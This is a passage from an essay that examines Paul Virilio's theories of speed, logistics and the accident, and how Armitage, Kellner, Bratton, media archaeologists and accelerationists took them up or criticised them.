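# Paul Virilio's influence on media theory and later technology critique

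## Virilio's ideas and John Armitage's scholarship, 1977 to 2015

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) was a French urbanist and essayist who wrote about speed, war and how machines fail. The son of a Breton mother and an Italian communist father, he spent the Second World War as an evacuee in Nantes. He trained as a stained-glass artist and took up architecture without any training in it. After the liberation he found many German bunkers on the nearby beaches. He photographed them for years, wrote his first major book about them (*Bunker Archeology*, 1975), and with the architect Claude Parent designed a church at Nevers that looks like a bunker. In 1968 the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris asked for him as a professor, and he taught there until 1998. He had little regard for sociology and called himself a critic of the art of technology.

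### Speed, supply and failure

Virilio called his subject dromology, the study of how speed shapes society and power, from the Greek *dromos*, a race or racecourse. He explained it most plainly in conversation with the British scholar John Armitage, in *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond* (1999). He said that every society has a hierarchy of wealth and a matching hierarchy of speed. The fastest people are at the top, put there by cavalry and warships in the ancient world and by railways and data networks in the modern one.

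Virilio contrasted democracy with "dromocracy", rule by those who control speed and movement. His historical test case, as Armitage retells it in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, is the medieval walled town. Walls slowed attackers and townspeople alike, and whoever held the walls held power. When weapons became lighter and faster, wars of movement replaced sieges and the walled town lost its military purpose. Virilio thus explained the passage from feudalism to capitalism by mobile weapons, rather than by economics as Marx had. He supports this bold claim more with striking juxtapositions than with evidence that could decide between the two explanations.

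Virilio saw logistics, the organisation of supply, movement and storage, as the permanent preparation for war, which continues in peacetime. The extreme case is nuclear deterrence, which he called pure war because it shapes scientific research for decades without being fought. Armies also need pictures, and he called their supply the logistics of perception. At the start of the First World War, gunners aimed from maps, but their own shells destroyed the landmarks on which the maps relied. By the end of the war, staffs were working from aerial photographs assembled into mosaics on tables. Virilio had done this work himself as a conscript on a French army staff in Germany. He connected it to the camera-guided missiles of the 1991 Gulf War and to his larger thesis that war and cinema developed together.

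Virilio used "accident" to mean the specific failure that people invent together with a technology. Whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and trains and aeroplanes bring derailments and plane crashes. He meant this partly as a rule for studying technology, because people look at the vehicle and forget the wreck. He wanted science museums to put a hall of accidents next to each hall of machines, and he later staged a similar exhibition, *Unknown Quantity*, at the Fondation Cartier in Paris.

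For Virilio, an integral accident is a failure that happens everywhere at once because the systems involved are connected worldwide. He reasoned that ships and trains move at relative speeds, so an accident such as a shipwreck happens in one place, whereas signals move at the speed of light, so a failure that travels with them has no single location. His example in 1997 was the stock exchange, where programmed trading can spread a small fall around the world at once. He called that autumn's Asian financial crisis "almost an integral accident".

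Virilio's category of the generalised, or integral, accident is less precise than it looks. He included Chernobyl, but fallout travels only at the speed of the wind. A reactor leak and a market crash both affect a great many people because those people depend on the same air or the same market, and speed is only part of the reason. He also changed what belonged in the category. In 1997 the radioactivity left by a nuclear war was one of his two main examples of the generalised accident. Two years later, in Virilio and Armitage, *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, he said that the atomic bomb causes only a specific accident and that the "information bomb", his name for the destructive potential of networked computers, causes the integral one. The media theorist Sean Cubitt (2020), in *Virilio and Total Thought*, notes a similar drift across the books, in which the train wreck, atom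 bomb, information bomb and genetic bomb start out separate and end up as parts of a single catastrophe. This drift makes the concept grander and much harder to use.

Several of Virilio's other coinages matter to how later writers used his work. Polar inertia is the stillness that absolute speed produces, because nobody needs to go anywhere once sights and sounds arrive instantly. Its emblem is the billionaire Howard Hughes, shut up in one room of a Las Vegas hotel and watching the same film again and again. The aesthetics of disappearance concerns images like film frames, which work because each one vanishes, unlike a painting, which stays on its canvas. A vision machine sees without a human observer, as a cruise missile does when it picks out the window it will fly through. Endo-colonisation happens when a state treats its own population as a colony. Virilio later extended the term to pacemakers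 and other implants, which he saw as occupying the body.

Virilio's work reached English readers out of order. As the writer McKenzie Wark observes in *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration*, they first met him through *Pure War* (1983), a set of interviews by Sylvère Lotringer, the founder of the publisher Semiotext(e). The same press published *Speed and Politics*, which had come out in French in 1977, in 1986 and again in 2006, with an introduction by the design theorist Benjamin Bratton. *War and Cinema* took five years to appear in English, and *Bunker Archeology*, which grew out of his early sketches of bunkers on the beach, took nineteen. The philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari also drew on him in *A Thousand Plateaus*, which appeared in English in 1987 and in which Virilio counted 27 references to himself. It is not surprising that English-language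 critics grouped him with the Parisian postmoderns.

### Is Virilio hypermodern?

Armitage thinks critics have wrongly classed Virilio as a postmodernist. Postmodernism here means both the view that modern faith in progress, reason and large historical explanations has run out and the art and architecture that suit that mood. In 1997 Armitage suggested to Virilio that his work was better described as "hypermodern", since it both intensifies and displaces modern thought. Virilio said he totally agreed. *Beyond Postmodernism?* gives the full argument and lists the critics who, in his view, misclassified Virilio: the geographer David Harvey, the Nietzsche scholar Geoff Waite, and the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, in *Fashionable Nonsense*.

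The evidence for separating Virilio from postmodernism is mostly good. He called postmodernism a catastrophe in architecture, the only field in which he thought the word had any meaning. His reference points were modernists: Kafka, the Futurist Marinetti, Einstein, and the phenomenologists Husserl and Merleau-Ponty, who studied experience as people live it. He had no use for the linguistics and psychoanalysis on which French structuralism rested. He was a practising Christian and a humanist who found Nietzsche's philosophy "physically repulsive". Jean Baudrillard held that simulations had replaced reality, while Virilio held that one reality replaces another. Virilio also made an exception to Jean-François Lyotard's claim that the grand narratives had ended, because he still held to the narrative of justice.

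All of this shows what Virilio is not, but Armitage explains much less about what "hypermodern" means. He describes it as "the cultural logic of contemporary militarism", which identifies Virilio's subject but not his way of thinking, and he admits that the term is tentative. A modernist with a dark view of technology would fit every item on the list without needing the prefix "hyper". Much of the evidence is also Virilio's description of himself, given to an interviewer who had just suggested the term to him.

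Some evidence also supports the opposite view. Virilio told Armitage that, as an anti-totalitarian, he took great joy in the break-up of unified space into fractal pieces. He accepted that the grand ideological narratives were finished, except for that of justice. Armitage concedes that Virilio's "substitution" is remarkably similar to Baudrillard's "simulation". Harvey's complaint was also partly about Virilio's frenetic prose, which he thought copied the rush it described. Armitage replies that Virilio valued interruption and the sudden stop. This is true of Virilio's intentions, but a reader may still find the writing frenetic.

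The label helped distinguish Virilio from Baudrillard, but it explains very little, and Armitage seems to have dropped it. He did not use the word when he went through his own books one by one in *Remembering Paul Virilio* (2019).

### The physics

Armitage's answer to Sokal and Bricmont does not address their argument, because it is about whether Virilio is postmodern, and their argument hardly depends on that. They say they sympathise with many of Virilio's political and social views. They object to his science, especially his use of the most basic terms in the study of motion.

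In *Open Sky*, Virilio mentions acceleration and deceleration and wrongly adds that physicists call these positive and negative velocities. Velocity is how fast something moves and in which direction, while acceleration is how quickly velocity changes. A train running at a steady 300 kilometres an hour has a high velocity and no acceleration. When it brakes while still rolling forward, its velocity is positive and its acceleration negative. Sokal and Bricmont introduce the error as a minor example and wonder whether it deserves stress, but in a footnote they call the confusion systematic and list further pages. Their criticism holds, though one English translation makes the error worse. The French word *vitesse* means velocity here, but the translator chose "speed", which in physics can never be negative.

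Virilio's confusion of speed with acceleration matters more for dromology than the two physicists said. He treats the velocity pyramid, a claim about who is faster than whom, as if it were the same as the acceleration of history, a claim about change over time. A society could keep large differences in speed for centuries without anything in it speeding up, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

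The rest of the chapter is harsher. Relativity sorts the intervals between events into time-like, space-like and light-like. Virilio writes as if the light-like interval had only recently appeared, but only telecommunications is new. He says that a "logistic equation", mass times velocity, describes his "dromospheric space". Mass times velocity is momentum; the logistic equation, dx/dt = λx(1 − x), comes from the study of populations. He may have wanted a formula for logistics, where it does matter how much an army moves and how fast. He also says that Gödel's theorem proves that a thing exists without producing it, but Gödel's proof constructs a proposition that the formal system can neither prove nor refute.

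Virilio offered a partial defence of his references to relativity, telling Armitage that he meant "Not the physicists' relativity, but our relativity", the kind that people live through with telephones and live television. That distinction would excuse loose uses of the term, but not a passage in which he quotes two particle physicists on commuting observables, a technical notion from quantum mechanics, and declares that there is no better description of what real-time technologies do to the city.

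Armitage offers another defence of Virilio's thought. He doubts that there is much to gain from establishing whether it is true, since its responses to technology are ethical and emotional. Virilio did not want to be defended this way. In the Kosovo interview, he said that events since 1984 had proved his book on the logistics of perception totally correct. His claim about aerial photographs can hold up when checked without relying on Einstein, and so can much of the integral accident, which requires only signals that move too fast for people to stop them.

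### Three interviews and a shelf of books

Armitage interviewed Virilio three times. The first interview, at the École Spéciale in November 1997, is the source of definitions that much later commentary relies on. The conversation became awkward when Armitage passed on a question his students always asked, which was what they should do about any of this. Virilio replied that political struggles had disappointed him, that they lagged far behind technology, and that he now worked with homeless people.

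The second interview, in September 1999, dealt with the Kosovo War, which NATO had fought almost entirely from the air. Virilio described Kosovo as a fortress with a roof but no walls, in contrast to Hitler's Europe, which Allied airmen used to call a fortress without a roof. He thought the United States had used the war to test a new deterrence based on information systems instead of nuclear weapons.

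Armitage and Virilio had their third conversation in May 2009, talking for a whole morning in a bar in La Rochelle. In the part that Armitage (2009) published in *2030*, Virilio discussed the financial crisis. He said that the first bankers were horsemen, so capital has always meant acceleration as well as accumulation. Now, he argued, acceleration had overtaken accumulation altogether, which Marxism never anticipated. Virilio had changed his position and was now saying that the economy of speed had replaced the economy of wealth. Armitage had earlier stressed that Virilio did not believe this, and thought only that the two had to be studied together.

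The books grew out of this contact. *Virilio Live* (2001) collects Virilio's conversations with Armitage and others, including the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler, on subjects from architecture to the integral accident. Armitage treats the interview as a research tool. This suits Virilio, who said he believed in suggestions and not in explanations, because he has to give a definition when asked directly. The drawback is that Virilio's reading of his own work becomes the standard one. *Virilio Now* (2011) added essays by other writers on finance, war and catastrophe, alongside the second half of the 2009 conversation.

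In *Virilio and the Media* (2012), his first single-author study, Armitage argued for Virilio as a media theorist, beginning with logistics and perception and moving on to new media, the city and the museum of accidents. *The Virilio Dictionary* (2013) contains entries by several contributors, from "Accident" to "Writing"; Graham's entry, *Politics* (2013), is three pages long. The format suits a writer who coined so many words, though it also makes them easier to use without the arguments behind them. In *Virilio for Architects* (2015), Armitage returned to Virilio's early work on bunkers and the "function of the oblique", the theory that people should live on sloping floors. He traced the theory's influence on Jean Nouvel, a former assistant to Virilio and Parent, and asked whether Virilio, who used bare concrete and disliked ornament, was just a modernist architect.

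Armitage mainly explained and advocated Virilio's ideas, but he also extended them. He turned the velocity pyramid into a pun about class, with mobile global elites above and the "(s)lower classes" below. The harshest reading of Virilio by a sympathetic critic came from someone else.

### Kellner's charge of technophobia

Douglas Kellner is an American critical theorist. His essay appeared in 1999 in the same journal issue as Armitage's first interview, which he had read and cites. The argument of Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, can be set out in steps:

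1. Virilio takes his model of technology from war. Cities begin as garrisons, industry begins as the supply of armies, and military need drives invention.
2. He applies that model unchanged to computers and networks, which is why he describes an "information bomb" with fallout and radiation.
3. The model does not fit them. Cold War states built large central machines, whereas the personal computer and the internet are small, decentralised and playful, and give a voice to people whom big media had shut out.
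4. Technology is contested ground, where companies, governments and citizens struggle over its use. Virilio describes no such struggles and neglects profit, so technology seems to move by itself.
5. He never states the values by which he condemns it. Nor does he look for better uses, as the German critic Walter Benjamin did when he hoped to turn new media to progressive ends.

Kellner concludes that Virilio's work is one-sided and technophobic, and that Virilio laments technology when he should offer a political critique of it. Kellner also credits Virilio for his writing on military technology and on war and cinema, and as an antidote to the boosters of the computer age.

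Virilio had already told Armitage, in a remark his defenders quote, that his view of technology is "catastrophic, not catastrophist". He lived through bombing and occupation as a child, and this shaped his perspective, but he does not preach doom or enjoy it. That is a fair account of his motives, though it doesn't answer Kellner's argument, which is not about motives. If anything, the remark concedes the argument's first step, that war supplies the model. In the same answer, Virilio also says that only an integral ecological accident can stop technical modernity and that he is, in a certain way, forecasting one, which is close to a catastrophist's position.

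Virilio gives better replies elsewhere in the interviews. Kellner's claim that he fails to articulate any positive side of new technologies is too strong. Virilio told Armitage that electricity is a wonderful device, that he had nothing against the internet as such, and that he was an Apple fan who loathed Microsoft's monopoly. He thought in terms of gains and losses. The lift, for example, saved time but did away with the grand staircase. On politics, he told Armitage in 1999 that "Resistance is always possible!", and called for a democratic technological culture, in which citizens and ministers would understand machines as they understand books. He also had a good answer to Kellner's contrast between hard military capitalism and a softer "Microsoft capitalism". The mapping software FalconView ran on ordinary Windows computers, and Virilio pointed out that Bill Gates had just published a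 book describing how it would help to destroy bridges in Kosovo.

Other passages support Kellner. When Virilio called implants a new eugenics, Armitage objected that this is hard to say to somebody whose life depends on a pacemaker. Virilio answered that such things always begin with the people who need them and are eventually forced on others, but he didn't explain why this must happen. He likewise wished for a democratic technological culture without saying who would build it or against whom. Even when he discussed capital, in 2009, he said that acceleration had overthrown it and named no firm or class that gained.

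Virilio's famous phrase explains his perspective, and his remarks on gain and loss show that he was not simply a technophobe. Neither resolves Kellner's objection that his account leaves out agents. This objection is the most important one for anyone who wants to use dromology to analyze power, because rule by speed still requires people who rule.

In 2005 the geographer Nigel Thrift took the point about Virilio's temperament further. According to Armitage, Thrift argued that the terror Virilio found in everyone's thoughts and conversations was a sign of Virilio's own paranoia, perhaps rooted in the Second World War. Armitage replies that readers should see Virilio as a concerned neighbour and friend, but this does not show that other people felt the terror he described.

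## Benjamin Bratton's 2006 introduction, logistics and media archaeology

Kellner objected that Virilio explained every technology by war. Benjamin Bratton, then teaching in Los Angeles, kept the military model but put much less emphasis on combat. In *Logistics of Habitable Circulation*, his introduction to the reissue of *Speed and Politics*, Bratton (2006) starts from the claim that Virilio's modernity is "logistical". He means that Virilio writes about whatever makes war possible, such as ports, surveys, roads and camps, and seldom about war itself. Bratton takes his definition of logistics from *Pure War*, the interviews of 1983, so from the first paragraph he interprets *Speed and Politics*, published in 1977, through a later book.

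### From sloping floors to software

The introduction's title adapts "habitable circulation", the principle behind Virilio and Parent's sloping floors of the 1960s, which people would both live on and move along. Bratton reads everything Virilio wrote from the mid-1970s as a belated thesis on whether such an architecture was possible. He thinks Virilio eventually gave it up because other media had taken over steering movement. The first half of this reading is well founded, since Virilio himself carried the phrase from buildings to politics. In *Speed and Politics* (2006), he describes the city as only a stopover on a longer route and adds that, as he has said before, "there is only habitable circulation".

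Bratton next discusses Virilio's description of the sea as a naval glacis. A glacis is the bare slope in front of a fortress, which the defenders keep clear so that attackers have nowhere to hide. Virilio applied the term to the sea because a fleet meets no permanent obstacle there and can go anywhere. States then tried to make land equally open. In 1790 French army engineers set out to extend the glacis over the whole country. Later the tank crossed fields as if it were sailing, and Virilio suggested calling it "sans-terrain" instead of all-terrain. He also described the street as a new coastline, with each house a seaport from which to measure the passing crowd.

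Those ideas are all Virilio's, and Bratton adds an account of administrative paperwork. His example, taken from the geographer Gilles Palsky, is a 1782 chart by Charles de Fourcroy that shows Europe's cities as geometric figures sized by population, regardless of their location. An official with such a chart can compare places without visiting them, and Bratton treats it as a forerunner of the shared spreadsheet. The connection with the sea is weaker than he suggests. A fleet was dangerous largely because nobody on shore knew where it was, whereas administrators count things to keep track of them. Free movement and close supervision can go together, as they do in a container port, but the maritime image covers only free movement.

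Bratton also gets one quotation wrong. He has Virilio say that "All [cities] are uncertain places" that act as brakes between two speeds of transit. Bratton supplied the word "cities", but Virilio's sentence is about the outskirts, shantytowns, poorhouses, barracks and prisons that held migrants and the poor at the city's edge. A draft posted on a blog in August 2006 has the same error without the brackets, so this is a misreading and not a printer's error. The mistake matters because Virilio does say here who slows whom. The bourgeois city lets a migrating proletariat lodge nearby, under watch, and keeps it at a distance from the city proper. That at least partly answers Kellner, but Bratton turns it into a general property of cities.

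Bratton then argues that software does work that walls, gates and boulevards once did. He places the turning point in May 1968, when, he says, President de Gaulle appeared on television instead of on the balcony of the Hôtel de Ville, and the broadcasts calmed the streets by keeping the nation watching a screen. But de Gaulle's televised address of 24 May failed. The speech that turned the crisis in his favour was broadcast on radio six days later, and several hundred thousand of his supporters marched down the Champs-Élysées the same day. Virilio's own opening chapter better describes how media relate to the street. He quotes Goebbels on conquering the state by conquering the streets, and describes Japanese militants who film and tape-record their clashes with the police. Their cameras are part of the street battle and do not replace it.

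Bratton marks most of his updates with the word "today", so a careful reader can tell them apart from Virilio's text. But the publisher's abstract for the 2006 edition lists Virilio's projectiles (fortresses, soldiers' bodies, ships) and adds "now information and computer technology" without distinguishing this addition from the original theory.

### A supermarket shelf and a map

Bratton's best example is the supermarket shelf, which he calls a human interface to a network of ordering software, steel containers, offshore factories and the rules for transferring goods between ships, trains and lorries. A shopper sees only the shelf, but the purchase is also a command, which software can pass back along the chain as a demand for one more packet. Bratton compares the stock in transit to a "fleet-in-being", the naval term for a fleet that ties down an enemy merely because it might appear. He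 places Dubai Logistics City, then still a plan, at the far end of the network and describes it as a utopia "of and for objects".

Bratton uses the example to extend Virilio's argument from people whom a state moves or detains to goods that companies move, which Virilio had not done. Virilio wrote that the installations at the edges of cities and highways rebuild the old fortress, with its trenches and gates, for "the whole primordial control of the masses". Bratton quotes this and adds, "Of the masses of things, that is." The change gives dromology some of the commerce that Kellner found missing, since the companies Bratton describes guard their brands more closely than anything else.

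It also makes speed less important. Container ships are slow, and their operators often slow them further to save fuel. Retailers need goods to arrive when expected and at a low price, so Virilio's velocity pyramid does not explain much about logistics.

Bratton's example of a map that becomes a tool is Google Earth, which was about a year old when he wrote. Its designers borrowed the look of battlefield simulators built on satellite images. Users could search it, and an open programming interface let them attach other streams of data, public or private, to places on the globe. Bratton concluded that it was turning from a map with interactive features into a "meta-interface", through which people act on the world as well as look at it. Personal life becomes more logistical because someone arranging an ordinary day now uses the same kind of picture as a military staff.

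The aerial mosaics Virilio describes are the obvious forerunner, and the gunners he writes about were already using maps as tools in 1914. Bratton adds that civilians now have the staff officer's view and that the picture responds to them. In 2006 it responded only a little, since people could view and annotate places on Google Earth but couldn't move anything on the ground. Ride-hailing apps, which came a few years later, fit his description much better because a passenger can change a car's course by touching a map.

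### Accidents that bind and "accidents of theory"

The boldest claim in the introduction is that accidents, rather than control, form a community's strongest bonds. Bratton draws on Giorgio Agamben's view that sovereign power is clearest in the camp, a place that the law itself sets outside the law. He also draws on Slavoj Žižek's view that a community is bound less by obeying its law than by identifying with a particular way of breaking it. Bratton treats the accident as the technological version of these exceptions to the law, one that every system contains. People watch catastrophic failures with horror and fascination, and he thinks this makes the accident "a critical source of solidarity".

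Bratton concedes that Virilio might not recognise the argument, and it has a gap. Žižek has in mind people who break a rule together or quietly condone breaking it, whereas nobody in a power cut has broken a rule. Bratton's own example also weakens the argument. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Louisiana Superdome filled with people displaced by what he calls "a slow war of systemic neglect", and television coverage of their misery drew high ratings. The viewers may well have been fascinated, but it is hard to see what bound them to the people inside.

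He also stretches Virilio's idea of the accident when he adds greenhouse gases, as the accident of the internal combustion engine, to Virilio's example of the shipwreck. An engine emits carbon dioxide when it is working properly. If normal exhaust counts as an accident, so does any harmful effect, and the concept loses Virilio's sharper point that each machine has its own way of failing.

Bratton uses "accidents of theory" to mean cases in which institutions learn from their critics. Advertising strategists, for example, study Guy Debord, who attacked consumer society as a spectacle. Virilio told Lotringer in *Pure War* that military academies studied him, and Bratton agrees ("indeed he is") but names no academy. Bratton's main example is the Israeli brigadier general Aviv Kokhavi, who led attacks in Nablus and whom Bratton describes as an avid reader of Deleuze and Guattari. They distinguished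 "striated" space, which walls and borders divide, from "smooth" space, which people can cross in any direction. Bratton takes a quotation from an article by the architect Eyal Weizman, in which Kokhavi says that Israeli officers speak of smoothing out space when they want to operate as if it had no borders.

This is evidence about Deleuze and Guattari, not Virilio. It is also weak evidence about Kokhavi, because the words are those of Shimon Naveh, a retired brigadier general who taught military theory to Israeli officers and whom Weizman also interviewed. Some of Virilio's ideas may have reached the officers indirectly, since Deleuze and Guattari drew on his account of the sea when they described smooth space. "Accident" is also an odd word for what happened. An accurate description of how armies use space is useful to an army for the same reason it is useful to the army's critics, and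 an officer can use it without anything having failed.

### What *The Stack* does with the accident

Ten years later, Bratton's *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty* (2016) described worldwide computing as six stacked layers: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. A user's request travels down through the layers and the result travels back up. Bratton calls this structure an "accidental megastructure", a phrase MIT Press still used to advertise the tenth-anniversary edition (2026).

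The phrase sounds like Virilio, but Bratton means "accident" in a more ordinary sense that is nearly the reverse of Virilio's. Dumas Primbault (2020) explains in *Spéculations accélérationnistes* that, for Bratton, nobody planned the whole, which grew out of many small decisions that answered local needs. In a passage from *Pure War* that a blog reprinted as *The invention of the boat was the invention of shipwrecks* (2015), Virilio reverses Aristotle, for whom an accident was whatever a thing could have or lack and still be itself. Virilio says that "the accident is becoming necessary", because every technology "programs" its own accident, a failure that had to come with the invention. Bratton's megastructure is instead a working system that need never have come about.

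Elsewhere in the book, Bratton draws more closely on Virilio. Wark, reviewing it for Public Seminar (2016), says that Bratton follows Virilio in holding that any technology produces its own kind of accident, and adds that accidents also produce technologies. The example is what Bratton calls the First Sino-Google War of 2009, when Google's borderless network came into conflict with the Great Firewall that the Chinese state uses to filter the internet. Both sides developed new technical strategies as a result.

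The reversal is an improvement. Virilio studied the wreck for what it revealed about the ship and was less interested in what people built afterwards. But the loss of the *Titanic* led governments to agree on rules for lifeboats and a constant radio watch. The Chinese case is a weaker illustration, because most of what a company and a government do in a conflict is deliberate.

Bratton was less generous to Virilio in *The Black Stack* (2014), an earlier essay on the same model. He looks forward to a future platform "defined by the productivity of its accidents" and suggests that one of "the integral accidents of the Stack" may be to demote human beings from authors of the planet's present age to supporting actors in the next. Bratton uses Virilio's term "integral accident" without naming him or sharing his dread. He thinks the option that looks worst may show the best way out, an attitude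 close to the one in his 2013 essay on accelerationist aesthetics.

In *The Stack*, Bratton returns to the Google Earth argument as well as the accident, and states the argument more neatly. He says that an image becomes a technology once someone can use it to control what it represents. This idea about interfaces from the 2006 introduction probably mattered more to his later work than anything he did there with the shipwreck.

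Dumas Primbault complains that the six-layer model is not based on empirical study and ignores existing research, such as Nicole Starosielski's mapping of undersea cables. It concerns a French translation that leaves out the long middle part on the layers, so it may be unfair to the whole book. The complaint also raises a question about Virilio, whom other scholars have presented as an ancestor of that kind of research.

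### Did Virilio help to found media studies of logistics?

Ryan Bishop and Jussi Parikka, who direct a research unit on media archaeology at Winchester School of Art, wrote the obituary essay *Blitzkrieg Baby* (2018). They call Virilio "a crucial early developer" of media studies of logistics and name Ned Rossiter, Starosielski and Lisa Parks as later contributors. Scholars in this field treat cables, satellites, ports and warehouse software as media because these carry signals and help determine where people and goods go.

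Their evidence is Bratton's description of Virilio as a thinker of logistics and a sentence from Bratton's introduction, from which they infer that Virilio helped to develop the field. This evidence shows that Virilio wrote about logistics early. To show that he influenced later scholars, they would need to cite passages in which those scholars use his work, and they cite none.

Rossiter's own chapter, *Logistical media theory, the politics of time, and the geopolitics of automation*, opens with the worry that provincial habits of thought keep media theorists from dealing with infrastructure, which was not Virilio's concern. Scholars also commonly trace the term "logistical media" to the American media historian John Durham Peters, who wrote about calendars, clocks and towers as devices that arrange people and things in time and space. Peters's approach to the subject does not begin with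 armies. Virilio most plausibly had a direct influence on Parks, whose work on satellites and military images is closest to his subjects, but the obituary does not show that he did.

Virilio was certainly early, but it is unproven that he was a "developer" of the field, and Bratton's introduction seems to have done much to create that impression. Bishop and Parikka can show that they use Virilio's work without making this claim. *A Triptych of Indeterminate Objects in the Urban Metabolism* (Bishop, 2020) is an essay on glass, dust and the atomic bomb that openly builds on his ideas.

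### Kittler's camera and Parikka's viruses

Media archaeologists explain present media through older, forgotten or failed devices and how they physically worked. Much of the field goes back to Friedrich Kittler, who drew on Virilio. Kittler cites *War and Cinema*, published in French in 1984, in *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, published in German in 1986.

Virilio and Kittler both discuss the camera that the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey built in 1882 to photograph birds in flight. It looked like a rifle, and its photographic plate turned between exposures much like a revolver's cylinder between shots. Virilio sees the device as evidence that aiming and filming belong together. Kittler agrees but is more interested in the mechanism. He ties the history of the film camera to that of automatic weapons, borrowing from the historical part of Virilio's work.

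In *Digital Contagions* (2007), Parikka borrows Virilio's concept of the accident and treats computer viruses as a general accident of network culture. A virus copies itself through functions that network users need, such as running programs from elsewhere and passing files along. A review in *Theory, Culture & Society* credits him with showing that viruses are central to the history of networked computing. Parikka's is one of the better uses of Virilio's concept because the failure depends on specific features of the machine, as a shipwreck depends on features of the ship.

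A computer virus is awkward to call an accident because somebody has to write it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he intended and crippled thousands of computers. He wrote the program deliberately, but its speed was an accident. The American defence research agency responded by setting up a permanent emergency team for network security, which is a clearer example of Bratton's reversal than the one he chose.

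Virilio is hard to count as a media archaeologist, mainly because he cares about machines chiefly for what they do to people's senses. In the obituary, Bishop and Parikka acknowledge that he is "a very human-centric thinker" and say that when technical perception outruns the body, he sees "a loss to be mourned as well as feared". Kittler, by contrast, opens his book by claiming that media determine our situation, and elsewhere in it refers to "so-called Man". He thought that people knew nothing about their senses until media supplied models of them, so there was no natural way of seeing for the camera to take away. A follower of Kittler would study how the plate advances in Marey's rifle, while Virilio would ask how learning to see through a gunsight changes a person.

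McQuire (2019), in *Virilio, the ‘Infra’ Urban and the Logic of Big Data*, connects Virilio with the novelist Georges Perec and describes Virilio's early wish to recover everyday city life through photography and writing. His concern with the vision machine, and with the surveillance it allows, later overtook this wish.

Cubitt (2000), in *Transport, Transmit, Translate*, rejects the idea of unspoiled perception, saying that there has never been a "primordial experience" to serve as a ground. If Cubitt is right, Virilio can still say that a new medium makes people see less, or gives armies more power. But he would have to compare one trained way of seeing with another instead of contrasting the machine with nature. Crogan thinks Virilio's work already puts humanist ideas of space, time and history in question, including his own. That may be true of Virilio's theory of the accident, but the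 mourning that Bishop and Parikka describe remains.

Virilio's method fits media archaeology more easily than his sense of loss does. Morrow and Shields (2019), in *Paul Virilio*, describe it as a clinical method of picking out a symptom, gathering many details around it, and using the past to diagnose the present. A media archaeologist can work that way without sharing his diagnosis. Parikka has done something similar with operational images, the filmmaker Harun Farocki's term for pictures used to carry out an operation, such as those from a missile's camera, instead of to show something to a viewer. In their obituary of Virilio, Bishop and Parikka linked these images to his work on war, but a book excerpt Parikka (2022) posted four years later approaches them through early twentieth-century astronomical imaging.

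## Accelerationism and theories of social acceleration, 2005 to 2025

Accelerationism is the view that people should push capitalism's technical and social processes further instead of slowing them down. Its left-wing supporters hope this will lead beyond capitalism, while its right-wing supporters are content to let capitalism continue. Virilio spent forty years warning about speed. In Levi Strauss and Dery (2018), *A Tribute to Paul Virilio*, a set of short memorial pieces, the American cultural critic Mark Dery wrote that accelerationism owes Virilio "an obvious philosophical debt", although its strategy would have appalled him.

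The second half of Dery's claim is well supported. Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019) report in *Virilio's Parting Song* that Virilio's last work compares the cult of speed to sun-worship and calls it masochistic. Evidence that accelerationists drew on Virilio is much harder to find, and Dery names none who did.

### A genealogy without Virilio

Accelerationists most often quote a passage from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) that asks where the revolutionary path lies. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari suggest the opposite, going further into deterritorialization, their term for the process by which capitalism detaches people and things from their places and customs. They take the slogan "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche, who wrote in an 1887 notebook that the levelling of Europeans ought to be hastened.

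Virilio published *Speed and Politics* five years later. By then, two other French writers had tried to outdo Deleuze and Guattari, as Noys (2014) recounts in *Malign Velocities*. Jean-François Lyotard claimed in 1974 that industrial workers had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies and villages, and he called their exhaustion "masochistic", a word Virilio later used as a reproach. Baudrillard answered in 1976 that only death could overturn the system.

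These dates don't rule out a later influence, but the subject matter also differs. Virilio was writing about the speed of trains and signals, whereas Deleuze and Guattari wanted to hasten the loosening of social ties, which could continue even if trains and signals got no faster.

In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land and his circle at Warwick University turned the idea into a celebration of capitalism as an inhuman intelligence that would eventually discard humanity. According to Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, Land combined Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, Deleuze and Guattari, complexity science, rave music and cyberpunk fiction. Benjamin Noys, a British critic of the tendency, named it "accelerationism" in 2010. He later realised that the word appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*, which he had read. In 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek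 adopted the unflattering label for the left in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*.

*#ACCELERATE#*, the 2014 anthology that gave the movement a canon, includes no text by Virilio. It begins with Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and continues through Samuel Butler, Thorstein Veblen and Shulamith Firestone to the French writers of the 1970s, then to Land and the manifesto. Mackay and Avanessian, who edited it, concede that other texts could have been included. A chapter of Virilio's *Speed and Politics* would have fit well beside their selection from Jacques Camatte, a pessimist who thought capital had absorbed human beings so thoroughly that the only course left was to abandon its world.

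Srnicek and Williams don't mention Virilio either when they describe their manifesto's influences in *Speed Trials* (Salemy, Srnicek and Williams, 2015). They name the 2008 financial crisis, the failure of the Occupy protests, and the philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani. Their interviewer, the curator Mohammad Salemy, then suggests that accelerationists have hardly dealt with war. Williams replies that the question is whether military imperatives are becoming independent of states and capital, and he doubts that they are. Virilio had argued in *Pure War* thirty years earlier that something close to this was happening, but Williams instead mentions Manabrata Guha, who writes on network-centric warfare.

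Noys, accelerationism's main opponent, made more use of Virilio. He cites *Speed and Politics* four times in *Malign Velocities*, in his chapters on Italian Futurism, fantasies of merging with machines, and cyberpunk.

### The route through *A Thousand Plateaus*

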